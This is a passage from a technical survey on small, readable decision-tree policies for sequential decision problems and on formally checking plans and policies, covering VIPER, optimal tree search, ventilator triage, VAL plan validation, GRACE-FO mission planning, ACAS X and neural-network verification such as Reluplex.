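The shortfall is the sum of the losses from each of the copy's actions, averaged over the states that the copy visits. The one-test tree for the rover loses 3 points on three afternoons in ten, which gives the earlier figure of 0.9. Bastani and colleagues use this formula to prove that, with their weighting, the shortfall grows at worst in proportion to the number of steps, provided the copy is accurate in the critical states. DAGGER's guarantee allows it to grow with the square of that number. But their proof makes an assumption about the learning problem that decision trees don't satisfy, so it explains why VIPER might work without guaranteeing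 that it will.

The experiments give some idea of how large the trees have to be:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong, with one paddle | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 0 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 20 | 127 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

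The node counts include the leaves, so the pole-balancing tree has a single test. In Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a 31-node tree draws with the opponent and a 127-node tree wins nearly every point. A perfect score takes 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for the tree produced by DAGGER. The half-cheetah tree performs about 4 per cent worse than the network it imitates and is far too large for anyone to read.

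Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could verify, and a 769-node tree suits that purpose. A person could follow one decision through it in a minute or so, but to predict the paddle's behavior over a whole rally, they would have to repeat this for every move.

Their simplified Pong tree also shows that a perfect score is weak evidence of safety. The tree played perfectly in 50 trial games, but a verification program then found that it could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The original network handled that case correctly, so the copying had introduced the fault. The researchers found the faulty part of the tree and added one test at the top. The program then proved that the repaired tree never loses, provided the ball has a minimum vertical speed. Repairing a network by hand would be much harder.

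### Searching for the best tree directly

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that better weighting cannot fix a flaw in imitation, which is that a strong policy's actions are right only if the machine can keep following that policy. Suppose a rover's best route is a narrow ledge that needs a dozen precise turns. A tree too small to store those turns should take a longer route, but imitation trains it to head for the ledge.

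In one example, an agent has to cross a slippery grid of 12 by 12 squares without falling into holes. The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side. VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves to copy the optimal policy's actions there, although an agent following the tree never reached that side. The remaining leaves were too few to avoid the holes on the left.

Vos and Verwer therefore drop the original policy and search for the tree with the highest expected reward. They start from a standard way of solving an MDP as a linear program. Let $x_{s,a}$ be the expected number of times the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted, and let $p_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$. The program solves

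$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a} R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} T(s',a,s)\,x_{s',a}.$$

The constraint requires the machine to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Without further constraints, this program finds an optimal policy without limiting its size. Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no variables that choose one test for each branching node and one action for each leaf. They also constrain $x_{s,a}$ to be zero unless $a$ is the action at the leaf that $s$ reaches. A commercial solver searches the combinations and keeps an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. When its best tree reaches that limit, the solver has proved the tree optimal for its size.

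They gave the solver two hours on each of 13 small problems and allowed trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves. A score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the optimal policy. On four problems (blackjack, stock control, traffic lights and moving through a three-dimensional grid), VIPER and the direct search both scored at least 0.98. The other nine separated them more clearly:

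| Problem | States | VIPER | Direct search | Proved best for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Slippery grid, 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.83 | 0.95 | Yes |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Slippery grid, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 | No |
| Computer network A | 256 | 0.88 | 0.92 | No |
| Computer network B | 256 | 0.59 | 0.58 | No |
| Computer network C | 128 | 0.57 | 0.70 | No |
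| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 | No |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 | No |

VIPER does poorly on XOR for a different reason. The right action depends on a combination of two conditions, neither of which is informative alone, so an algorithm that adds one test at a time has no good first test to choose.

Vos and Verwer conclude that small problems involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability. This is fair for the seven problems that the solver finished, where limiting the tree to depth 3 lowered the score by at most 0.05 on their scale. On the other six, the scores give only an upper limit on this loss. In noughts and crosses, for example, VIPER found a tree that scored 0.80 while the solver was still at 0.43, so the solver's result is weak evidence of how good a small tree can be. Nobody yet knows whether the score of 0.52 on the tiger problem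 is due to the depth limit or to the unfinished search.

The direct search also showed that an exact copy of the optimal policy can be much larger than necessary. In the three-dimensional grid, a program that reproduced the policy in every state needed 68 tests, while a tree with seven tests performed just as well.

Direct search needs a complete MDP, whereas VIPER can learn from a simulator. The running time of direct search can also grow exponentially with problem size. The stock control problem, with 101 states and 100 actions, already allows about 10³⁰ trees and took the solver 42 minutes on average.

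Newer methods have raised this limit. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rules out whole groups of small policies at once instead of testing each one, and reports speeds orders of magnitude above the earlier solver. The method can also shrink trees from other methods. On an MDP with 1.5 million states, about half as many as in the digging rover's model, it removed 90 per cent of a tree and lost 1 per cent of the optimal performance. *SPOT* (2025) also reports optimal or nearly optimal trees on problems where the solver of Vos and Verwer fails or takes too long. Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle, but a reduced tree can still be large, since removing 90 per cent of a 10,000-node tree leaves 1,000 nodes.

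### Policies as short programs

A tree with a fixed action at each leaf needs many leaves to approximate smooth behaviour. If the right push on a cart is three times the tilt of its pole, a program can compute it in one line, while a tree needs a separate leaf for each step of its approximation. This probably accounts for much of the half-cheetah tree's length. Programs can also loop and store information, as Chapman's block-stacking routine did.

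Several researchers have looked for forms between a tree and a full program. For a second version of the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues put a linear formula at each leaf, and a three-node tree again earned the full score. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) presents a method for copying a complex policy into a simpler class, such as linear formulas. The method concentrates on the states that matter most, and the paper bounds how far the copy's performance can differ from the original's.

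Programs are harder to find than trees because changing one line can change everything a program does, whereas a tree grows one test at a time and each test can be judged as it is added. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method that searches for programs by imitation. According to Bastani and colleagues, its programs did worse than neural networks even at balancing the pole, where a tree with one test gets a perfect score.

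### States that have to share an action

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) explains why small trees are hard to compute. Bellman's method chooses the best action for each state separately, but in a tree, all the states that reach the same leaf must share an action, so the choice for one affects the others. The paper proves that finding the best tree is NP-hard even for a single decision, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

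They also prove that the best tree can depend on where the system starts. Suppose the rover must use the same activity every afternoon. With the usual drive times, the panorama is best, averaging 4.2. If the next rock is closer, so that the rover has four, three or two hours left with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, drilling averages 7 and the panorama only 5.4. The optimal policy is the same for both rocks because it chooses an activity based on the time left. A small policy is chosen to suit the likely conditions, so a team that reuses it elsewhere may lose more performance than it did in the original setting.

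The best size-limited tree policy may need memory. If two states share a leaf, earlier events can indicate which state is more likely, and so which action is better. An optimal policy without a size limit never needs memory, because it already distinguishes the two states.

Grand-Clément and colleagues deal with these problems by approximation. Their algorithm works backwards through time like Bellman's, but it fits a tree at each step and values later steps using the trees already chosen. The states reached at each step depend on earlier decisions that haven't been chosen yet, so the algorithm treats all states as equally likely. There is no proven limit on how far its result may fall below the optimum.

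They applied it to the question of which COVID-19 patients should get a ventilator when a hospital runs short. Their data covered 807 patients on ventilators at Montefiore hospitals in New York between March and May 2020, of whom 543 died. The hospitals never ran out, so the researchers simulated a shortage with 180 ventilators and assumed that 99 per cent of patients refused one would die:

| Rule | Average deaths | Deaths above the 543 observed |
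|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for the MDP | 568.5 | 25.5 |
| Tree policy | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |

All but the last rule in the table use the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. The tree policy denies a ventilator to patients who score 11 or more at first, and withdraws it from those who score 10 or more at later reviews. It results in 5.6 more deaths than the optimal policy, which is 1 per cent of total deaths but 22 per cent of those due to the shortage. It also saves 8.8 lives compared with the official guidelines, which were written by experts and are about as easy to read. Switching from the guidelines to the tree therefore saves more lives than switching from the tree to the less readable optimal policy would.

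In the simulation, policies that took age or other illnesses into account, including optimal ones with no size limit, unexpectedly did no better than those that used the SOFA score alone, and some did worse. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest that splitting 807 patients into more groups left too few in each to estimate the probabilities well. The best detailed policy can't do worse than a simpler one if the model's probabilities are exact, but it can when they are estimated from limited data.

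### Does Rudin's claim carry over?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful, and that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards can mislead. Her argument concerns predictions, such as whether a patient will have a stroke. Each prediction stands alone, so a model that agrees with a better one 99 per cent of the time can be worse in at most 1 per cent of cases. A policy makes a sequence of decisions, and a single wrong one can make the whole task fail, even if the policy agrees with a better one 99 per cent of the time.

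Rudin later helped to test the idea on sequential decisions. In *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022) prove that every maze with $k$ box-shaped obstacles in $d$ dimensions has an optimal policy that is a tree of depth $O(\log k + 2^d)$. In two dimensions, the depth grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of obstacles.

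The proof extends the edges of every obstacle into lines across the maze, dividing it into rectangles. The agent can move freely within a rectangle, and some shortest route always runs from corner to corner. An ordinary route-finding algorithm computes the distance from each corner to the goal. The tree then finds the agent's rectangle in a few tests, each of which halves the possibilities, and picks the best of its four corners in a few more. Mazes usually have many equally short routes, and the method picks one that is easy to describe.

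However, a shallow tree can still be large, because depth measures only how many tests it takes to reach one decision. Ten obstacles can produce up to 21 lines in each direction, and so as many as 484 rectangles. The agent can find its rectangle in about ten tests, but the complete tree can have hundreds of leaves. An operator could look up any single move but would struggle to check the whole policy. The theorem also assumes that every move either works as intended or fails with a fixed probability and leaves the agent where it was, so it doesn't cover a rover that slips sideways on sand.

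Mansour and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much performance a readable policy would have to give up in Go, chess or most Atari games, where no one has found one that plays well. On present evidence, Rudin's claim holds for many small sequential problems, and the ventilator study suggests that it may hold more often when data are scarce. The assumption that a close copy performs about as well as the original has not carried over to sequential problems.

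### Problems whose good policies have no short form

Some problems have a short description but no short solution, so a better search will not help. Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) proved this in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* for factored MDPs, which describe a state by several variables and give a short rule for how each one changes. Thirty yes-or-no variables produce about a billion states, but the description may fit on a page.

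The result relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory, PSPACE ⊄ P/poly. It means that some problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input have no circuits of polynomial size.

The proof is based on a game between Arthur and Merlin. Arthur can do only short calculations and flip coins. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the answer to a hard question is yes. Arthur sends Merlin random challenges and checks his replies. Earlier work had shown that every problem in PSPACE has such a game, in which Merlin can convince Arthur if the answer is yes, but almost never if it is no.

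We can write this game as an MDP. The state records the question and the conversation so far, the actions are Merlin's replies, and the randomness comes from Arthur's coin flips. The reward is 1 if Arthur ends up convinced. Arthur's rules are simple, so the MDP has a short description, and its optimal policy is to play Merlin perfectly.

Suppose a small circuit could play Merlin well. Arthur could play against the circuit a few times instead, see whether it convinced him, and so answer the hard question with a moderate amount of computing. Every problem in PSPACE would then have small circuits, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works even for a policy much worse than the optimal one, and Allender and colleagues extend the result to policies that earn only a polynomially small fraction of the best reward.

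The theorem addresses a case left open in the dispute over universal plans. Ginsberg had counted arbitrary policies, and Chapman replied that real tasks have structure. These MDPs have structure, since each follows from a short set of rules, but their good policies are still enormous. However, the theorem covers problems that the researchers constructed for the proof, and nobody has shown that planning a rover's day resembles a game against Arthur. A team that wants to know how much performance a small policy would lose on its own mission has to measure it.

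*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) describes a broad class of MDPs whose rules fit in small fixed-depth circuits, but whose exact action values need exponentially large fixed-depth circuits. The optimal policy may still be short, because it only has to specify which action is best, not by how much.

### Small trees over obscure variables

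Every measure in this section counts nodes or depth, which doesn't show whether a reader understands the tests. The tree for Atari Pong uses the paddle's acceleration and its jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), and the maze trees compare weighted sums of coordinates. When Grand-Clément and colleagues added age and other illnesses to their model, they used an algorithm to sort patients into ten clusters and included the cluster number in the state. A tree whose only test is "is the patient in cluster 7?" would be as small as a tree can be, but a doctor could not apply it without looking up what cluster 7 contains.

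The SOFA score combines several measurements, but intensive-care doctors use it every day. "Battery below half" is similarly familiar to a rover team. Engineers can limit the search for a policy to variables that operators already use, but this usually lowers performance because it leaves fewer policies to choose from. None of these studies ran an experiment with people to test whether operators understand the resulting policy.

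## Checking a plan and checking a policy

A program can check a plan or policy whether or not a person can read it. How it does so depends on what the engineers have built:

| What engineers check | What they supply | What the program does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Rules for each action, starting state, goal, plan | Simulates the plan step by step | A pass, or the condition that failed |
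| Plan with uncertain timing | Time limits and a range for each duration | Looks for a way to react that always works | A strategy, or the finding that none exists |
| Policy for a known MDP | The MDP, the policy, a set of unsafe states | Works backwards through time | The probability of reaching an unsafe state |
| Neural network | The network, a region of inputs, a limit on the outputs | Bounds the outputs over the whole region | A proof, a counterexample or no answer in time |

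In every row, the program takes the engineers' model and specification as given, so none of these checks can reveal that a real battery drains faster than the modelled one.

### Simulating a plan

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file lists the actions, what must be true before each one (its preconditions), and its effects. Another gives the starting state and the goal. The standard checker, VAL, reads both files and a plan. It tries to execute the plan, tests each action's preconditions and compares the final state with the goal, as *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes.

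Actions that take time need a little more care. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, split each one into a start, an end and a condition that must hold in between. A camera, for example, may need the robot's arm to stay still throughout the exposure. The checker sorts all the start and end times and updates the set of true facts at each one:

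$$M_{i+1} = (M_i \setminus D_i) \cup A_i.$$

Here $M_i$ is the set of facts that are true just before the $i$-th moment, and $D_i$ and $A_i$ are the sets of facts that become false and true, respectively, at that moment. The checker also confirms that the preconditions hold, that nothing has violated the condition of an action in progress, and that simultaneous changes don't interfere with each other.

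A plan with $n$ actions has at most $2n$ of these moments, so checking it takes little computation. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) similarly notes that simple plans are finite, so a program can check them by simulating them. The checker follows only one sequence of actions, though the planner may have searched through millions to find it.

*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) uses VAL to check plans for Beagle 2, a lander that failed on arrival at Mars in December 2003. In the paper's example, an operator wants to examine a rock shortly after dawn. The first plan moves the lander's arm near the rock, takes a close-up picture and then starts a long series of microscope images. VAL rejects the plan because the microscope has not been focused and the arm is not yet at the rock.

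Repair software adds a focusing step and another arm movement. After a second round of changes, that movement overlaps with the close-up, which needs the arm to stay still. The software then schedules the picture 99 seconds earlier and delays the later steps by 66 seconds, and the plan passes.

The researchers next gave VAL the same seven-line plan with the battery close to its minimum charge at the start. This time the plan failed, because early in the morning the instruments would use more power than the solar panels produced. A pass therefore applies only to the starting state in the file. If the lander starts with less charge than the team assumed, the team has to run the check again.

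Plan checking becomes difficult when a quantity changes continuously, as the battery's charge does. VAL has to solve equations to find out whether the charge drops below the limit between two steps. Fox and Long show that this remains manageable if each quantity follows a simple linear or quadratic formula and simultaneous effects don't interact. If the environment can start processes and events of its own, no algorithm can check every plan. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) proves this by constructing a plan that is valid only if a given computer program eventually stops, which is also impossible to decide in every case. VAL avoids the problem by accepting only restricted models, in which, for example, one event cannot set off another.

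The checker can also contain mistakes. Abdulaziz and Koller point out that VAL is a fairly complicated C++ program, although a checker ought to be simpler than the planner it checks. They wrote a short mathematical definition of a valid plan and a new checker, and used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that the checker matches the definition. On plans for problems from a 2014 competition, its results always matched VAL's. It was slower but never took more than a second per plan. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the input files, so users still have to trust that code.

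### Branches and uncertain durations

A branched plan is correct if every route through it is correct. The tree-shaped plan for five of the rover's afternoons has 3⁵ = 243 routes, and the plan for ten afternoons has 59,049. The checker can reuse its work on steps that several routes share, but the total work still grows exponentially with the number of afternoons. If the branches rejoin every evening in the same state, three short checks per afternoon are enough.

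Uncertain durations create a different problem, because a drive that takes two to four hours has infinitely many possible lengths. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (Bhargava and Williams, 2019) compares methods that handle whole ranges of durations at once. These methods represent a plan as a set of time points, such as the start and end of each action, with limits on the time between them.

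In the simplest case, the team controls every time point, and the program only has to check whether the limits contradict each other. Suppose a drive of at least four hours is followed by a panorama of at least three, and both must finish within six hours. Together they take at least seven hours, one more than the deadline allows. On a graph of the limits, this contradiction appears as a loop whose lengths add up to −1. With $n$ time points and $m$ limits, finding such a loop takes at most on the order of $mn$ steps.

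If the rover cannot control how long the drive takes, the answer depends on what it knows and when. In these examples the drive takes two to four hours:

| What has to exist | Example that meets it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed schedule that works for every duration | Start a two-hour image at hour 4 and finish by hour 6 | About $mn$ steps |
| A rule that reacts to events as they happen | Start the image within half an hour of arriving | About $n^3$ steps |
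| A schedule for each duration, known in advance | Switch on a heater exactly one hour before arriving | coNP-complete |

The second example has no fixed schedule, because no single start time suits both a two-hour and a four-hour drive. The third would require the rover to know during the drive when the drive will end. For a "coNP-complete" problem, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

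A daily plan with a hundred actions has about 200 time points, so checking it takes roughly 200³, or 8 million, steps, which a computer can handle easily. The check becomes much harder when the plan also has branches that depend on conditions the rover observes during execution. *Dynamic Controllability of Conditional Simple Temporal Networks is PSPACE-complete* (2016) shows that checking whether the rover can always react correctly is then PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. These results describe the worst case, and particular plans can be much easier to check.

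*Flexible Plan Verification* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2009) treats such a plan as a game between the spacecraft and its environment. The spacecraft controls when its own actions start, and the environment determines how long the uncontrolled ones take. A model checker (a program that searches all possible behaviours of a system) looks for a strategy that reaches the goal without an error, whatever the environment does. If the checker finds one, the spacecraft can follow it. Otherwise, the checker returns a counter-strategy that shows how the plan can fail. Cesta and colleagues tried this on a model of a remote spacecraft that had to fit science, maintenance and communication around its orbit, and reported encouraging running times.

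Teams that let a spacecraft make its own plans also want to know whether the planner could produce an unsafe one. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, explain why an ordinary model checker gives misleading answers to this question. In their microwave example, the checker reports that somebody could start the oven with the door open. A planner asked to heat food would never do this, because the resulting error state doesn't lead to hot food. An engineer who changes the model to prevent it may block useful plans. Shrinah and Eder therefore have the checker look only for sequences of actions that break the safety rule and still reach the goal. Each result covers only one goal and one starting state.

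### The probability of reaching an unsafe state

A plan checker normally decides whether a plan can fail. For a policy in an uncertain environment, the answer is often that it can, so engineers ask how likely failure is. Probabilistic model checking computes this number from the MDP and the policy. If $B$ is the set of unsafe states and $\pi_t(s)$ the action that the policy takes in state $s$ at time $t$, then the probability $P_t(s)$ of ever reaching $B$ before the horizon $H$ is

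$$P_t(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in B,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \notin B \text{ and } t = H,\\ \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi_t(s),s')\,P_{t+1}(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Computing a policy's risk uses Bellman's backward calculation without the search for the best action, since the policy already specifies one. It therefore takes no longer than computing the policy did. The time required depends on the number of states and transitions.

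Suppose that drilling has a 1 per cent chance of jamming the drill for good. The optimal afternoon policy drills on three days in ten, so the risk is 0.3 per cent per afternoon. Over five afternoons, the risk is 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5 per cent. Over a hundred afternoons, it is about 26 per cent, which a team that looked only at the single-day rule might not expect. If the true chance of a jam is 2 per cent, the hundred-day risk rises to about 45 per cent.

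*Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations* (Rommel, Hibbard et al., 2025) applies this approach to GRACE-FO, a pair of satellites that have measured Earth's gravity field since 2018. One satellite's accelerometer has failed, and a thruster leaks. Atmospheric drag gradually lowers the satellites' orbits, faster when the Sun is active, and they have little fuel for climbing back.

The researchers model the mission as a finite-horizon MDP running from May 2018 to December 2029. The policy specifies each month whether to raise the orbit and by how much. The state consists of the altitude (1,500 bands between 300 and 500 km), the fuel (500 levels) and the time since the last manoeuvre. Rewards are higher at greater altitudes, where the data are better, and lower in orbits that keep passing over the same ground. The transition probabilities reflect uncertainty in solar activity and thrust.

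Altitude and fuel alone give 750,000 combinations for each of about 140 months, so a full table would have more than 100 million entries. A person reading one entry per second would take over three years, so following and checking this policy is work for a computer.

The specification has two parts: the satellites must never drop below 300 km, and after a manoeuvre there must be none in the next two monthly steps. In temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time, this reads

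$$\Box\big[(\text{manoeuvre} \rightarrow \neg(X\,\text{manoeuvre} \lor XX\,\text{manoeuvre})) \land \neg\,\text{below 300 km}\big],$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $X$ means "in the next step". The aim is to maximize the expected reward while meeting this specification with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$ that the team chooses.

The simulated satellites start at 490 km with 5 kg of fuel for raising their orbit. With solar activity fixed at its forecast value, the policy schedules a manoeuvre about every six months and ends slightly below 450 km. With uncertainty included, the fuel runs out in early 2025 in the worst case and lasts until 2029 in the best. Final altitudes range from below 300 km to 475 km and average 410 km. The safety calculation gives a nearly zero probability of falling below 300 km and a 95 per cent chance of finishing above 425 km.

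These figures seem inconsistent. If 95 per cent of outcomes are above 425 km and almost none are below 300 km, the average must be at least about 419 km. The 410 km figure may be the result of a run with average conditions rather than the average over all runs.

The method computes the best policy without the safety constraint and then checks whether that policy meets it, although the abstract describes a policy that "strictly enforces safety constraints". If the policy passes, it is also the best one that meets the constraint, since no other policy has a higher reward. If it fails, the method does not supply another policy, so the team has to look for one.

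The safety formula, as printed, also has a problem because at each step it uses the action most likely to stay safe instead of the action the policy chose. It therefore gives the safety of the safest possible policy, and the chosen policy can be no safer than that. If the software used the printed formula, the low reported risk may understate the chosen policy's risk.

The GRACE-FO experiment still shows that a computer can optimize and check a table far too large for a person to read. But the experiment is a simulation, and its guarantee covers only what the model contains. For instance, Rommel and colleagues leave out fuel leaks, arguing that daily attitude control causes most of them and orbit-raising has little effect.

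### From TCAS to ACAS X

Aviation has gone further by including an optimized table in its service standards. Large airliners have carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, since the early 1990s. It tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is likely. Engineers wrote its logic by hand, as rules based on how soon two aircraft will meet and how far apart they will pass.

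Hand-written rules can be hard to get right. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, and 71 people died. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Engineers later changed the rules so that TCAS would reverse its advice more readily in such a situation. Because many thresholds interacted, each such change could affect encounters the engineers had not considered.

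*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the replacement, ACAS X, which starts from an MDP of two aircraft approaching each other. A near collision, within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty, and alerts and changes of advice carry smaller ones. Bellman's method then produces a large numeric table. If engineers dislike how the system behaves in some encounter, they apply their judgement to the model instead of the rules, by changing the penalties or probabilities and computing a new table.

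Several groups looked for faults in the new logic. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking and had to write their own software because existing tools were inadequate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues used a program to search a simulator for the most likely ways a near collision could happen.

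In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the positions and speeds for which a given piece of advice keeps two aircraft apart, and proved the result for continuous motion with a theorem prover. In some cases, the advice in a development version of the ACAS X table conflicted with their theorem. The table could still be optimal for its MDP, which weighs the risk of collision against the cost of alerts. The theorem also relies on assumptions, including how quickly and strongly the pilot responds.

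No single proof covered all of ACAS X when it was accepted. Its developers relied mainly on flight tests and on simulations of very large numbers of encounters, based on recorded air traffic. They could also compare the results with TCAS, so ACAS X had to improve on a known system but didn't have to be perfect. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in 2018 and the standard for ACAS Xu, a version for uncrewed aircraft, in 2020. A planetary rover has no comparable record of encounters and usually no earlier system as closely matched to its task.

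### Proving bounds on a neural network

An early ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce such tables in a small fraction of the space. One set of 45 networks needed less than 3 megabytes. (These networks became a standard research test, but the ACAS Xu standard itself uses tables.)

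Compressing the table into a network makes checking harder. A program can check a table entry by entry, but a network accepts continuous inputs, and between any two tested points there are others where it might behave differently. Verification therefore has to cover a whole region of inputs. For example, engineers might require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

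Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$ for some weighted sum $z$. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to a linear formula, which makes the question easy to answer. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their proof shows that a network can represent a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which one has to make a list of clauses true, each of the form "A or B or not C". The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 when the three parts of a clause are true and 0 otherwise, the units compute

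$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1-a-b-c),$$

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. To rule out in-between values of an input $x$, the network also computes $\max(0,\varepsilon-x)+\max(0,x-1+\varepsilon)$ for some $\varepsilon$ below one half. This equals $\varepsilon$ only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. An input that meets these conditions and makes every $y$ equal to 1 solves the puzzle, so a fast method for all ReLU networks would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

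In practice, programs avoid checking most of the combinations by computing bounds. Suppose a tiny network scores drilling as $\max(0,t-3)+\max(0,4-t)$, where $t$ is the number of hours left, and the panorama always scores 1.6. The specification requires the rover to prefer the panorama when at least three but less than four hours remain. Over that range each term is at most 1, so the total is at most 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. If the program splits the range at 3.5 hours, one term is at most 0.5 in each half, so the total is at most 1.5, which is below 1.6 and proves the requirement. The true total is always 1 because one term falls as the other rises. The simple bound is higher because it is computed for each term separately, and programs that compute tighter bounds need fewer splits.

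Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements on the ACAS Xu networks. They proved, for instance, that dozens of the networks never give "clear of conflict" the best score when a fast aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching. They also found violations of other requirements. For example, "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score of the five outputs when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but most of the networks tested on this requirement gave it the worst score for some inputs. Some queries timed out before producing an answer.

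Even the successful proof covers only one decision in a narrow region, which excludes an aircraft 1,400 feet away. It doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) combined bounds on the network with bounds on the aircraft's motion to track all the ways an encounter could develop. It proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X were safe, but found potentially unsafe encounters when the aircraft were allowed to manoeuvre more freely.

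Verification programs have become much faster since *Reluplex*. Researchers have compared them in an annual competition since 2020, and α,β-CROWN, which combines tight bounds with repeated splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2024. The worst-case running time is still exponential, and for the largest networks in the competition, the programs usually check the effects of tiny changes to a single image, not long sequences of decisions.

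A verified network can also fail because the proof treats numbers as exact while the computer rounds them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures in regions where a verifier had certified networks as safe. Another response to doubts about verifiers is to check their proofs with a smaller program that has itself been proved correct, as Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) did in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Their approach resembles what Abdulaziz and Koller did for plans.

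Faster tools have not solved this problem for robots that learn from experience. Quartey (2026) writes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that learned policies still give weak guarantees about what will happen and why. His robots learn to predict the effects of their actions as explicit facts that a planner can use, such as whether they are holding an object. He notes that any assessment of such a robot still depends on the assumptions in its models.

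### Chien's four obstacles

In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, Chien (2022), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, asks why spacecraft engineers make so little use of proof. His survey of autonomous flight software found that teams put most of their effort into testing and expert review. Apart from a few cases, such as the model checking of Remote Agent, the formal methods they used were mainly tools that scan code for common errors. Chien describes four obstacles to wider use.

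The specification problem is that a proof needs formal descriptions of three things: the software to be checked, how it works, and the conditions it must meet. The software already exists, but engineers often have to write the other two descriptions just for the proof. These can contain mistakes and may need verification themselves. For GRACE-FO, somebody had to choose the 300 km limit, and no calculation on the MDP can confirm that it is the right one.

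Spacecraft are hard to represent formally because they combine features that formal tools handle badly. A rover's plan often involves position, pointing, free space, continuous amounts of energy and several time scales all at once. Engineers can simplify the model, as Rommel and colleagues did by dividing altitude into bands about 130 metres wide, but the proof then applies only to the simplified model. Chien adds that practical problems are usually bounded, so tools don't need the most general forms of logic.

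A full proof often requires searching every possible execution, which may be infeasible because the numbers of routes and ReLU combinations grow exponentially. Engineers can instead search part of the space for violations. This often finds faults faster than ordinary testing, but if the search finds nothing, the unsearched part may still contain a fault.

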